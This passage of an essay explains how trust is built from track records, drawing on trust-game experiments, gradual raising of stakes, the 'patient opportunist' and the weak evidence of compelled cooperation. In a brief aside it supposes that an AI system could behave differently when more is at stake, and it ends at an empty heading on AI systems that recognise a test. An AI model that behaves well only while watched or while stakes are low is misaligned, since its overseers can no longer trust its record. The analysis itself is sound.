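| 99 times | 99% | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 999 | 1,998 | 2,997 |

Suppose parents think a babysitter's failure would be 99 times as bad as an evening out is good. If she looks after the child once a week while they stay at home, they need 99 good evenings, or almost two years, before going out is worth the risk. If she fails once, they need 198 good evenings, no matter when the failure happens. People usually shorten the wait by starting with small stakes and raising them.

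An estimate above the threshold can still be badly wrong. After 999 trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000, but if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a clean run that long would still occur about 37 per cent of the time. In general, if the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q (the *rule of three*). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures happen less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. At one evening a week, 3,000 evenings would take the parents 58 years. People therefore have to pool their experience when failures are rare but serious.

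Few people start from a flat prior, since they have usually met someone similar before. Suppose the parents think babysitters in general are 95 per cent reliable and give that belief as much weight as 20 evenings of experience. They then start as if they had already seen 19 good evenings and 1 bad one, whereas a flat prior is equivalent to one of each. When the loss is nine times the gain, they can trust a new babysitter at once. When it is 99 times the gain, they still need 81 good evenings. A good opinion of people in general can therefore replace a track record when the stakes are modest, but it saves little time when they are high.

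### How the count can mislead

The calculation assumes that every trial is the same task, that the same party performs it, and that the truster sees the result. All three assumptions are often false.

A babysitter who has spent 99 evenings with a sleeping six-year-old has shown little about how she would manage a sick baby. Tasks can also differ less obviously, in how much the other party could gain by cheating. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) describes an experiment in which 57 students decided whether to trust a partner in 24 games with different payoffs. The partners were much less likely to honour trust when betrayal paid them well (a correlation of −0.81 across the games). The students' decisions followed their own possible losses and gains closely (−0.91) and their partner's temptation much less (−0.41). Some students had to uncover the payoffs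 on a screen, and they skipped information about temptation about twice as often as information about their own risk. People who overlook temptation will probably fail to notice when a good record comes from tasks that offered little of it.

The trusted party can change too. A restaurant may keep its name when the chef leaves, and an AI model may behave differently after an update. Trusters can allow for this by ignoring old results, but then their record stays short. If only the last 50 dealings count, the estimate can never exceed 51/52, or about 98 per cent, so it can't reach a threshold of 99 per cent however well the trusted party behaves.

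Hidden failures do more damage, because the person deciding whether to trust counts them as successes. Parents who come home to a sleeping child don't know whether the babysitter would have heard the child cry. If only one failure in five is noticed, 3,000 trials with no noticed failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 200.

Pooling different people's experience also assumes that their reports are independent. Coleman's example is the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, where professors had little contact with graduate students but often discussed them. One professor would think well of a student, a second would rely on the first, and a third on the second. The first then heard the third's praise, took it for an independent opinion and became more confident. With a flat prior, a single success justifies putting the chance of another at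 67 per cent, but counting that success four times gives 83 per cent. When a professor eventually saw some disappointing work, the news spread the same way and the student's reputation collapsed. Coleman thought that people in a different position, such as fellow students, would often give more independent evidence, and that direct observation was the most likely to be right.

### Trust before any record exists

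People often act trustingly towards strangers whose records they cannot see. The best-known evidence comes from the *trust game*, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 32 pairs of students played the game once, with complete anonymity. Each player had $10. The sender could pass any part of it to the receiver, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver could return any amount. A receiver who cares only about money will return nothing, so a sender who expects this should keep the $10.

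Thirty of the 32 senders sent some money. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent everything. On average, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned more than the sender had sent, and another 12 returned a dollar or nothing.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. Senders passed only about 20 cents more, but receivers returned enough to give the senders an average profit of $1.10. Reading about strangers' conduct therefore seems to have affected the receivers more than the senders. A replication, *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, found weaker and more mixed patterns.

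The finding that people send money to strangers has held up much better. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed 50 per cent of their money on average, and receivers returned 37 per cent of what they could have returned. When experimenters triple the money, senders break even if they get back a third of the tripled sum, so on average they roughly recovered what they sent. The amount sent varied with whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated. In Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis with 84 replications, differences in procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in how much people sent.

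Most of the early players were students, but Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, found the same willingness among 7,236 people in representative samples from six rich countries. Senders passed 60 per cent of their money on average. How much they sent was related to how much they expected to get back, but the best predictor was how much they gave away in a separate game where the recipient could not return anything. The trust game therefore partly measures generosity.

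Some trust may also come from politeness. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which people could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who would receive $20 and could return $10 or keep it all. The researchers asked participants how likely the stranger was to return the money and what chance of winning they would need to make the same bet on a lottery. Judging by these answers, only 30 per cent should have passed the money on, but 64 per cent did in one study and 56 per cent in the other. Dunning and colleagues think people felt they ought to trust, because refusing would question the stranger's character. In a later pair of studies, 63 and 56 per cent of students trusted their partner, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in a game with the same payoffs in which both players moved at once. The students saw little resemblance between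 the two games.

This seems to conflict with betrayal aversion, which makes people demand better odds from a person than from a lottery. The results may differ because Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked for the lowest acceptable chance of meeting a trustworthy partner. A high answer insults nobody in particular, whereas refusing to send money to an assigned partner might insult that person.

A person who hands over $5 to avoid giving offence, while expecting to lose it, is relying on a stranger without trusting him. The high rates in these games therefore overstate how much people expect from strangers. Those expectations are often too low. In the $5 studies, participants guessed on average that 45 and 59 per cent of strangers would return the money, but 79 and 90 per cent chose to. Nobody who keeps the $5 finds out what the stranger would have done, so unjustified distrust can last a long time.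 Unjustified trust is easier to correct because people usually notice the loss.

### Past conduct and promises

In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, the economists Bracht and Feltovich (2009) tested whether people respond more to what others have done or to what they promise. Their 240 participants, mostly students, played a simple trust game for 15 rounds and changed partners after each one. An investor could keep 2 points or invest them. If she invested, the other player, the allocator, could split the proceeds so that each got 4, or keep all 8. Investing would gain or lose her 2 points, so it was a good bet if allocators split more than half the time.

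Everyone played the basic game for the first five rounds. In the last ten, some investors received a one-word message from the allocator saying what he would do, some saw his most recent decision, some got both, and some got neither.

| What the investor received | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 41% |
| Message | 41% | 40% |
| Last decision | 63% | 82% |
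| Both | 71% | 88% |

The messages made no significant difference, whether or not investors could also see a past decision. Investors who saw that the allocator had split last time invested 83 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when they saw that he had kept everything. The past decision was a sensible guide, because allocators who had split before did so again in 85 per cent of cases, while those who had kept everything split in 52 per cent. Investors may have trusted the allocators who had kept everything too little, since 52 per cent is just enough to make investing worthwhile, but that figure comes from few cases.

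Allocators split twice as often when the next investor would see their decision, which suggests that being observed changed what they did. Bracht and Feltovich think that a few allocators may have preferred to share, and that selfish ones copied them while a good reputation still attracted investment. In the final round, which no later investor would see, allocators whose earlier decisions had been visible split only about as often as the others. An allocator's record therefore predicted their actions well while they had a reputation to protect, but not afterwards. A record made under compulsion is an even weaker guide to how someone will act once the compulsion ends.

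The result for promises is limited to anonymous allocators who lost nothing by breaking them. Sending the message "Split" was still a commitment, which is what Hawley's account of trust requires. In other experiments that Bracht and Feltovich review, free conversation improved cooperation, especially face to face. In an earlier experiment of their own, allocators lost money if they broke a promise to split, and cooperation became very high once the penalty was large enough. It is less clear how much a longer record would add. Two studies showed investors an allocator's whole history, and this increased cooperation in only one of them.

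### Whether trust is easier to destroy than to create

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) proposed the asymmetry principle: trust usually takes a long time to build, but a single mishap can destroy it. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes the study behind it. Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant, such as that it kept good records or that inspectors had found its records poor. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it.

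Some asymmetry would appear even if people updated perfectly. After 99 successes and no failures, the Beta estimate is 99.01 per cent. One more success adds about a hundredth of a percentage point, while a failure subtracts almost a whole point, roughly a hundred times as much. The news items were also not equally informative. Most people already assume that a nuclear plant keeps good records, so they learn little from hearing that it does.

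The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a party with a bad record. After 99 failures, one success should change the estimate a hundred times as much as another failure would. If people updated this way, those who distrusted an industry would respond most to good news about it.

The later studies give little sign that they do. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. In two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Eiser and White conclude from this and similar research that people tend to believe news that fits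 what they already think. This can be reasonable, since someone who distrusts a company has reason to doubt its good news. But it also means that critics may take years to give a distrusted institution any credit for improving, and that a trusted institution may survive failures that should have counted against it.

Eiser and White think the prospects for rebuilding trust are better than Slovic's principle suggests. They report that news about a general policy affects trust more than news about a single event, so an institution can gain more by changing its rules than by handling one case well. People also judge a forecaster who fails to predict a storm differently from one who predicts a storm that never comes, although a simple count of failures would treat both mistakes the same. In Eiser and White's research, one type of error increased trust.

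These surveys only asked people how news would affect their trust. Bracht and Feltovich's investors had money at stake, and they responded more to good news than to bad. Without any information, 40 per cent invested. Seeing that an allocator had split the money raised this by 43 percentage points, and seeing that an allocator had kept everything lowered it by 22. The comparison is imperfect, because investors who could see past decisions also knew that allocators had a reputation to protect. But good news should count for more in this situation, because most allocators without a visible record did not split, so investors had little trust to lose.

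## Why trust usually starts with small stakes

Parents who would need 99 good evenings before leaving a babysitter in charge can start by going to the corner shop for ten minutes, then go to dinner down the street, and months later go away for a weekend. Economists call this *gradualism*, which means starting a relationship with small stakes and raising them as the other party performs. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) gives the example of couples who go on dates, take holidays and live together before they marry. Another is progressive lending, in which microcredit lenders start borrowers on very small loans and lend more to those who repay.

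Smaller stakes do not change the odds needed to justify a single deal. Someone who lends £10 instead of £1,000 risks a hundredth as much but also earns a hundredth of the interest, so the threshold L/(L + G) stays the same. A small first loan makes sense because the lender risks only £10 but, if the borrower proves honest, also gains the profit on any larger loans that follow.

### How small stakes sort partners

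Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) describe small first stakes as a chance for people to show, with little to lose, that they are willing to cooperate and to judge whether others are. Whether dishonest people reveal themselves at this stage depends on how fast they expect the stakes to rise.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, consider a manager whose new employee may shirk. If she gives him a minor assignment, a dishonest employee can either shirk now, gaining a little but losing her trust, or work honestly and wait to shirk on a bigger assignment. The manager would like him to shirk now, while it does her little harm. But if she plans to promote him quickly, he will prefer to wait.

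Some arithmetic based on their model shows how quickly is too quickly. Suppose a month of honest work is worth 1 to the employee, and he values each month at 90 per cent of the month before. Working honestly for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If a single betrayal would bring him 15, he is an opportunist, because he will betray the manager sooner or later. Now let the stakes rise by a fraction g each month, so that honest work and betrayal both become more profitable. Betraying now brings him 15. Working honestly this month and betraying next month brings him

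1 + 0.9 × 15 × (1 + g)

This is more than 15 when g is above about 3.7 per cent. If the manager raises the stakes by 2 per cent a month, the employee betrays her at once. If she raises them by 5 per cent, he works honestly until the stakes stop rising and then betrays her. An employee who would gain 30 from a betrayal waits only if the stakes rise by more than 7.4 per cent a month. A slow increase therefore removes the most tempted people first.

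The manager may find it hard to keep to a slow schedule. After a few good months she thinks better of the employee and wants to promote him faster, and an opportunist who foresees this will wait for the faster promotion. The economist Joel Watson studied the problem in two earlier models, in which two partners are unsure of each other, set the stakes together, and can each cooperate or betray at any time. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (2002) finds that the arrangements that serve the partners best generally start small and separate good partners from bad ones quickly. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) assumes that the partners can revise their plans as they learn about each other. Under a strong version of this assumption, starting small is the only possible outcome, but good and bad partners separate less quickly.

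Watson also found that two good partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at the start, because the first stakes can be as small as necessary. Suppose only one partner in 1,000 is good, and a partnership with a good one is worth 100 in the long run. The chance of having found one is then worth about 0.1, so it makes sense to begin if the loss from a betrayal would be smaller than that. As bad partners betray and leave, those who remain are more likely to be good, which justifies higher stakes.

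The result shows that people can reach cooperation, but it may take a long time. It also requires stakes that people can make as small as they like, and many important tasks can't be divided that way. For example, a surgeon can't split a heart operation into small trials to build a patient's trust gradually.

Starting small can also discourage people from cheating one partner after another. Hua and Watson describe a 1996 model by Ghosh and Ray, in which people can leave a partner at any time and start again with someone who knows nothing about their past. If every new relationship begins with small stakes, a person who cheats and leaves has to go back to small stakes each time.

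This kind of strategic behavior doesn't matter when the doubt is about competence, because an incompetent supplier cannot choose to be competent only until a large order arrives. A buyer can therefore raise the stakes as fast as the evidence allows, provided small orders test the same skills as large ones. Even so, starting small is sometimes best, as in a 2003 model by Rauch and Watson in which both parties know the same things but are unsure whether they will work well together.

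### A game with three levels of trust

Kartal and colleagues built a game in which, each round, a sender either refuses to trust a receiver or chooses low, medium or high trust. The receiver then honours the trust or betrays it. The table gives the points for the sender and then the receiver, and how likely the receiver must be to be honest for the sender to break even in a single round.

| Sender's choice | If honoured | If betrayed | Break-even chance |
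|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24 and 15 | | |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 | 4/12, or 1/3 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 | 12/32, or 3/8 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 | 24/56, or 3/7 |

In a single round, the receiver must be almost as likely to be honest for low trust to be worthwhile as for high trust. Repetition lowers the chance of honesty needed for high trust. After each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so a pair plays four rounds on average. High trust in an honest receiver earns the sender an extra 32 points a round, or 128 in all. A betrayal costs 24 points once, because the sender then stops trusting. High trust from the start is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the receiver is honest exceeds 24/152, or about 16 per cent.

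The same calculation applies to a sender who builds up to high trust. The next table compares each plan with never trusting, assuming that dishonest receivers betray at the first opportunity.

| Plan | Average gain if the receiver is honest | Loss if not | Chance of honesty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 128 | 24 | 16% |
| Medium, then high | 116 | 12 | 9% |
| Low, medium, then high | 95 | 4 | 4% |

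Compared with choosing high trust at once, the slowest plan saves the sender 20 points with a dishonest receiver and gives up 33 with an honest one. Of these three plans, the slowest is best when fewer than about 28 per cent of receivers are honest, starting at medium trust is best between 28 and 50 per cent, and choosing high trust at once is best above 50 per cent.

Like the employee, however, dishonest receivers may wait for more trust before they betray it. In this game each round is worth half as much to a receiver as the one before. If he betrays low trust in the first round, he gets 42 points and then 15 in each later round, worth 57 in total. If the sender will move to medium trust in the second round, the receiver does better to wait and betray then, which is worth 65.5. If the sender will stay at low trust for a second round, waiting for medium is worth only about 55, so the receiver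 betrays at once.

The sender therefore does best by being slightly unpredictable. When one receiver in eight is honest, a sender whose low trust was honoured will, in theory, stay at low trust about four times in five and otherwise move to medium. In response, the theory has 8 out of 11 dishonest receivers betraying in the first round. A single honoured round then raises the chance that the receiver is honest from 12.5 to about 34 per cent, because most dishonest receivers would have betrayed.

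### When starting small costs more than it saves

Kartal and colleagues had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play the game. Some senders could use every level of trust, while others could choose only no trust or high trust. One of the eight receivers in each group was a computer that always honoured trust, and the players knew this. The researchers also varied how risky it was to trust outright. They measured the share of the joint gain from full cooperation that the players achieved. A share of 0 per cent means they did no better than without trust.

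| Version of the game | Human receivers who must be honest for immediate high trust to pay | Joint gain with every level | Joint gain with only none or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Honoured trust earns the sender less | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| As above, and three of the eight receivers are computers that always betray | 42% | 13% | 1% |

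Gradualism raised joint payoffs only in the last version, where high trust was riskiest, and lowered them in the baseline; the differences in the two middle versions were not statistically significant. In the last version, most senders who could choose only between no trust and high trust chose no trust, and a low-trust option gave them a way to begin. In the baseline, most senders given only those two choices chose high trust. When they could also choose low trust, 67 per cent began with it and only 9 per cent began with high trust, so they withheld high trust from many people who would have performed well.

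In the baseline, senders earned about the same with or without the extra levels, but receivers earned significantly less with them. Honest people who have to prove themselves miss out on larger dealings in the meantime, and whoever decides how long the test lasts may hardly notice.

Senders did better with the extra levels only in the last version, although in theory the levels should never harm senders, who can always ignore them. One reason is that receivers tended to honour high trust more often when it was the only kind available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that receivers may have taken frequent testing as a sign that betrayal was normal and that senders did not trust their good intentions. Alternatively, the extra levels may have led receivers to think harder about how to earn the most money.

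Critics of microcredit often argue that the first loans are too small to help the borrower, which should concern a non-profit lender that exists to help borrowers. Kartal and colleagues know of no field study showing that starting small and increasing loans slowly works best, and they propose that lenders test faster increases. They expect this gradual approach to help where few strangers keep their word and to be unnecessary, or even harmful, where most do. A lender whose borrowers nearly all repay has little to learn from a tiny loan. Their evidence comes mainly from students playing for about €33 each, but the reasoning also holds for larger sums.

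### Whether a gradual start makes people trust each other more

People seem to prefer a gradual start. In all four versions of Kartal and colleagues' game, more than half of the senders who could choose any level of trust began with a low one, and plans that fitted the theory earned them the most. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared small, increasing investments with a single investment, investments that could only decrease, and a game without these restrictions. Repeated games produced more cooperation than single ones, and players who had a choice seemed to prefer to build up gradually. The results were otherwise mixed, so the experiment does not show that small steps work better than other kinds of repeated dealing.

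Cooperating more is also different from feeling closer or expecting better conduct. Kuwabara and Sheldon (2012), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Exchange and the Development of Solidarity*, measured these feelings directly. Participants took turns sending points to an anonymous partner, which was really a computer program. In the first study, with 34 students, some partners sent the maximum from the start, while others began with a third of it and built up to the full amount by the middle of the game.

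Students whose partners had gradually become more generous rated the relationship as more cohesive (4.6 compared with 3.8 on a seven-point scale), even though they had received fewer points. But they did not trust their partners significantly more. Kuwabara and Sheldon think people see constant generosity as a trait of the giver, and growing generosity as a sign that the relationship is developing.

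Increasing how often people deal with each other had the opposite effect. In a second study, with 56 students, some partners sent their full amount every time, while others did so in only about a third of the early rounds. The irregular start reduced cohesion from 5.2 to 4.2 and trust from 6.0 to 5.0. A third study, with 95 participants, confirmed both patterns. A new colleague who offers a small favour every week may therefore make a better start than one who offers a large favour now and then. None of the programmed partners was secretly an opportunist, so the studies show how a gradual start feels but don't test whether it detects dishonesty.

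A small first step can also cause offence. Kuwabara and Sheldon cite a 2003 study by Pillutla, Malhotra and Murnighan in which people who received less than the full amount felt much less obliged to return anything, apparently because they took partial trust as distrust. Those players met only once, so larger amounts could not follow the small one. In a longer relationship, later increases can correct the first impression if the other person stays long enough to see them.

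Three experiments at the University of Waterloo seem to favour higher stakes. *Rewards of Risky Interdependence in Same- and Cross-Race Interactions* (Knox, 2025) describes how 578 students met a stranger, did some friendly tasks together and then played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the usual version, two cooperators earned $7 each, two defectors earned $3 each, and a lone defector took $10 and left the other player with nothing. Half of the pairs played a "risky" game, with real money for one round and choices that both could see. The others played a "safe" game, with imaginary money and secret choices.

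In the risky game, 94 per cent of players cooperated in every round, compared with 71 per cent in the safe one. Afterwards, players of the risky game rated their trust in their partner at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for players of the safe game. Some of the extra trust lasted into a negotiation between the same partners. Another 423 people who only imagined playing expected the two games to produce almost the same trust.

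The risky game differed from the safe one both in the money at stake and in whether players saw their partner's choices, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. Seeing the choices probably mattered more. Players in the safe game learned nothing about how their partner had behaved, so they had no new evidence on which to base trust. Changing the extra payoff for defection from $3 to $1 made no significant difference either. The results don't show that strangers should begin with large risks, because the top prize was only $10 and the students had already become acquainted and read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperation. But they do suggest that a first test should give the other person some real opportunity to take advantage, and that both sides should see what happens.

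### The patient opportunist

Starting with small stakes has a weakness, because a clever opportunist can pass every early test. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service. This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a while. In one version of the model, the importance of each decision varies at random, and the enemy can wait to betray the trust until a decision matters enough to be worth losing the reputation.

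Suppose a shop employs a bookkeeper whose job is worth £20,000 to her. If she steals, the owner will find out and dismiss her. She would not steal £5,000, but she would steal £50,000. As long as the sums she handles stay below £20,000, she behaves in the same way as an honest bookkeeper, who would not steal any amount.

If a bookkeeper has handled a business's money for 999 days without stealing, an estimate based only on that count gives a 99.9 per cent chance of another day without theft. That is a good forecast for a day of ordinary takings, but not for the day the owner sells the building and £500,000 passes through the account. A record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest person would have behaved differently. If the owner thought at the start that one bookkeeper in ten would steal if the sum were large enough, and that the rest never would, he should still think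 there is a one in ten chance that his bookkeeper would, because both kinds would have left the small sums alone.

Some real opportunists are impatient or short of money and will steal £50, so a clean record does rule them out. But many can wait until more is at stake. In the baseline of Kartal and colleagues' game, human receivers honoured 59 per cent of first-round offers of low trust, but only 29 per cent of medium and 24 per cent of high ones, so their conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to their conduct at high stakes. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had honoured low trust to imitate the honest computer, hoping that the sender would then trust them with more.

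The danger is greatest when the stakes jump. If the shop owner gradually increases the sums the bookkeeper controls, an opportunist may steal £25,000 because she doubts that a better chance will come soon. But if he goes straight from £5,000 to £500,000, she has no reason to steal until she controls the larger sum. The same reasoning favours widening an AI system's permissions in small steps, if the system could behave differently when more is at stake.

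The owner can also require a second signature on any payment above £20,000. This protects his money when the sum is large enough that keeping her job no longer gives her enough reason to be honest. But he learns little about what she would do with £500,000 on her own, because she never has the chance to take it.

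## Why compelled good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness

Contracts and fines can make dishonest people behave as well as honest ones, so good behaviour under them reveals little about character.

### What a cooperative act reveals

An act is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy people are more likely to do it than others. Suppose a new business partner is equally likely to be trustworthy or an opportunist. When nothing forces them, trustworthy partners cooperate 95 per cent of the time, because even they sometimes fall ill or forget, while opportunists cooperate 50 per cent of the time. A trustworthy partner is therefore 95/50 = 1.9 times as likely to cooperate as an opportunist. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*. Each cooperative act multiplies the odds that the partner is trustworthy by 1.9, so five acts raise them from 1 to 1 to about 25 to 1,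 a probability of 96 per cent.

Now suppose a contract with heavy penalties makes both kinds of partner cooperate 98 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent however many times the partner cooperates. Most real penalties are weaker, so the table also includes a moderate fine, which opportunists sometimes risk.

| | Trustworthy partners cooperate | Opportunists cooperate | Chance of trustworthiness after five cooperative acts | After a single failure instead |
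|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 95% | 50% | 96% | 9% |
| Moderate fine | 98% | 90% | 60% | 17% |
| Heavy penalty | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |

With the moderate fine, it takes 38 cooperative acts in a row to reach the 96 per cent that five voluntary acts give. Failures also become less informative, because a larger share of them are accidents.

Five voluntary acts are better evidence of how a partner will behave once penalties end than five compelled ones, but a simple count of successes treats them alike. A partner who has cooperated five times without enforcement has about a 93 per cent chance of cooperating freely the next time, compared with 72.5 per cent for one who did so under the heavy penalty. If a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success does good, trust is worthwhile only when the chance of cooperation is above 90 per cent, so only the first partner's record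 is good enough. While the penalty lasts, however, the second partner is safer to deal with.

The calculation assumes that people take enforcement into account when they judge each other, and that enforcement does not change how willing they are to cooperate. Experiments have tested both assumptions.

### What people infer from a contract

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two rival companies that agree to give up a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust each other, but if they sign a contract, each company assumes that only the contract restrains the other.

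In two laboratory experiments published in 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan had participants repeatedly decide whether to trust a partner. Some could use binding contracts, which guaranteed that the partner would cooperate, while others could use only non-binding ones, which amounted to promises. When the researchers took the contracts away, people who had used binding contracts trusted their partners less than people who had used non-binding ones. They had attributed the partner's cooperation to the contract, whereas people with non-binding contracts had attributed it to the partner. Part of the drop may have come from losing a familiar protection, since people who lose one may feel exposed whatever they think of their partner.

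The non-binding contracts seem to have helped more than the one-word promises did in Bracht and Feltovich's trust game. Investors in that game largely ignored the promises. They changed partners every round and could seldom tell whether a given allocator had kept his word. Seeing someone keep a promise they could have broken is better evidence of trustworthiness than the promise alone.

In *negotiated exchange*, two people bargain over terms and then make a binding agreement. In *reciprocal exchange*, each does things for the other without knowing whether or when the other will return the favour, as neighbours do when they lend each other tools. In *Risk and trust in social exchange*, Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) compared the two in the laboratory and found that reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and feelings of commitment. Signs that a partner was trustworthy also raised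 trust more in reciprocal exchange. The likelihood argument predicts this, because giving is stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the partner could have given nothing.

Risk may not explain the whole difference. Bargaining also reminds people that their interests conflict, which could lower trust even if the agreement weren't binding. Later experiments let partners break negotiated agreements. Trust then rose to the level found in reciprocal exchange only when partners were almost perfectly reliable. Removing the guarantee lets people show good faith or let each other down.

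*Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2024) measured how much less people learn from others' cooperation when it is enforced. Participants played games in which they could cooperate or defect, with randomly changing partners, and in some games defectors paid a fine. Players were 10 per cent more likely to cooperate if a past partner had cooperated, rather than defected, in a game without fines. If the partner had instead cooperated in a game with fines, the increase over the same baseline was only 5 per cent. Some of that 5 per cent must come from the absence of the defection, so players may have learned very little from the compelled cooperation itself.

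In the early games, players who had previously faced fines cooperated less than those who had not. They had seen less evidence that people in the group would cooperate voluntarily, and they had no reason to resent their current partners, who were new to them. This matters most in a group whose members are mostly willing to cooperate, because fines make them slower to learn that about each other. In a group of opportunists, fines would make people slower to learn that others are unlikely to cooperate voluntarily, so they might keep cooperating for longer than they otherwise would.

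### Whether control makes people less willing

So far, enforcement has only hidden what people are like. It might also make them behave worse, an effect that economists call *crowding out*.

In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published the best-known test. An "agent" had 120 points and could give any number to a "principal", who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or require a small minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if free and the minimum if required, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum.

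Each agent stated in advance how much he would give if left free and if forced to give a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave about 23 points on average if left free and 17.5 if forced. With a minimum of 5, they gave about 25 and 12. Forcing made the selfish agents give a little more, but it reduced what the generous ones gave by a larger amount, and many of the generous agents said they took it as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have foreseen this, since about seven in ten left the agent free in these two versions. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish agents roughly offset the loss from the others.

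The size of the effect is in doubt. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the experiment, with 364 participants, and the results largely conflict with the original ones. Agents still gave less voluntarily when a principal controlled them, but the difference was usually small. A firm that introduces mild controls may therefore lose some goodwill, but it should not expect its staff to stop making an effort.

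Minimum standards can also fail to create trust. In another trust game, experimenters made receivers return at least a fixed amount. The rule prevented the worst betrayals, but senders did not trust more and receivers did not reciprocate more. A sufficiently strict rule restored the players' total earnings but not their trust. The results fit the idea that players care about more than money and also use the game to learn what other people are like, which is harder when a rule forces those people to return money.

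People who get used to contracts may act less trustworthily once the contracts are gone. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, cites a growing body of research in which contracts and other enforcement devices undermined people's own motivation to cooperate. In such studies, people whose contracts ended became less trusting or less trustworthy than people who had never had any. Kuwabara found the same effect of contracts in a simulated online market, but reputation systems, such as buyers' ratings of sellers, had the opposite effect. Participants who had traded under ratings afterwards behaved better towards strangers and trusted them more.

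Ratings, unlike contracts, leave each decision to the seller and punish cheating only through lost business. Both a seller with good ratings and her customers can think of her as honest, although they may be partly wrong. In Bracht and Feltovich's final round, having had a visible record had no lasting effect on allocators' conduct, good or bad. The damage in these experiments seems to come mainly from devices that leave people little choice, rather than from consequences themselves.

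### What enforcement makes possible

Contracts can still help people build trust, because without one many of them would never deal with each other. A small manufacturer will not ship £100,000 of goods to a foreign buyer it has never met just to learn whether the buyer is honest. With a letter of credit, under which a bank promises to pay, the manufacturer ships the goods and learns at least a little about the buyer. Courts can help in a similar way, and may also make strangers more willing to trust each other in general.

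Contracts can teach partners about each other too. While drafting one, they have to agree who does what and what happens if something goes wrong, and they may discover that one of them is evasive about deadlines. Clear terms also prevent honest misunderstandings that would look like bad faith. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes work by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who question the usual assumption that contracts and trust replace each other and argue that formal contracts support cooperation between firms. Their evidence comes from real companies, which makes it more relevant to business than games between students, but it is hard to tell from it whether the contract or the trust came first. Firms that already trust each other may be the ones willing to spend months on a detailed contract.

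Experiments in laboratory markets, where researchers can vary trust and enforcement separately, support the same conclusion. Better means of enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was already high, but did little when trust was low. More trust also helped a lot when enforcement was good, and not at all when conditions for enforcement were poor.

Even under enforcement, people can show that they are trustworthy, because no contract covers everything. If a supplier faces a heavy penalty for lateness, delivering on time reveals little about her. But suppose she also phones to warn that a part may wear out early, when the contract doesn't require the warning and the buyer wouldn't have noticed the problem for years. If 60 per cent of trustworthy suppliers would make such a call, but only 20 per cent of opportunists would, the call should raise the buyer's estimate of the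 chance that she is trustworthy from, say, 50 per cent to 75, and a second one like it should raise it to 90. Falk and Kosfeld's principals could have reasoned the same way, since an agent who must give at least 10 points reveals almost nothing by giving 10 but shows some generosity by giving 30.

This suggests that a contract meant to show whether a partner is trustworthy, as well as to provide protection, should rule out the losses that would ruin either side and leave smaller matters to the partner's discretion. Small matters are an imperfect test because Sobel's patient opportunist behaves well until the stakes are high. But if the contract specifies every detail, even an impatient opportunist has no chance to reveal himself.

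### AI systems that recognise a test

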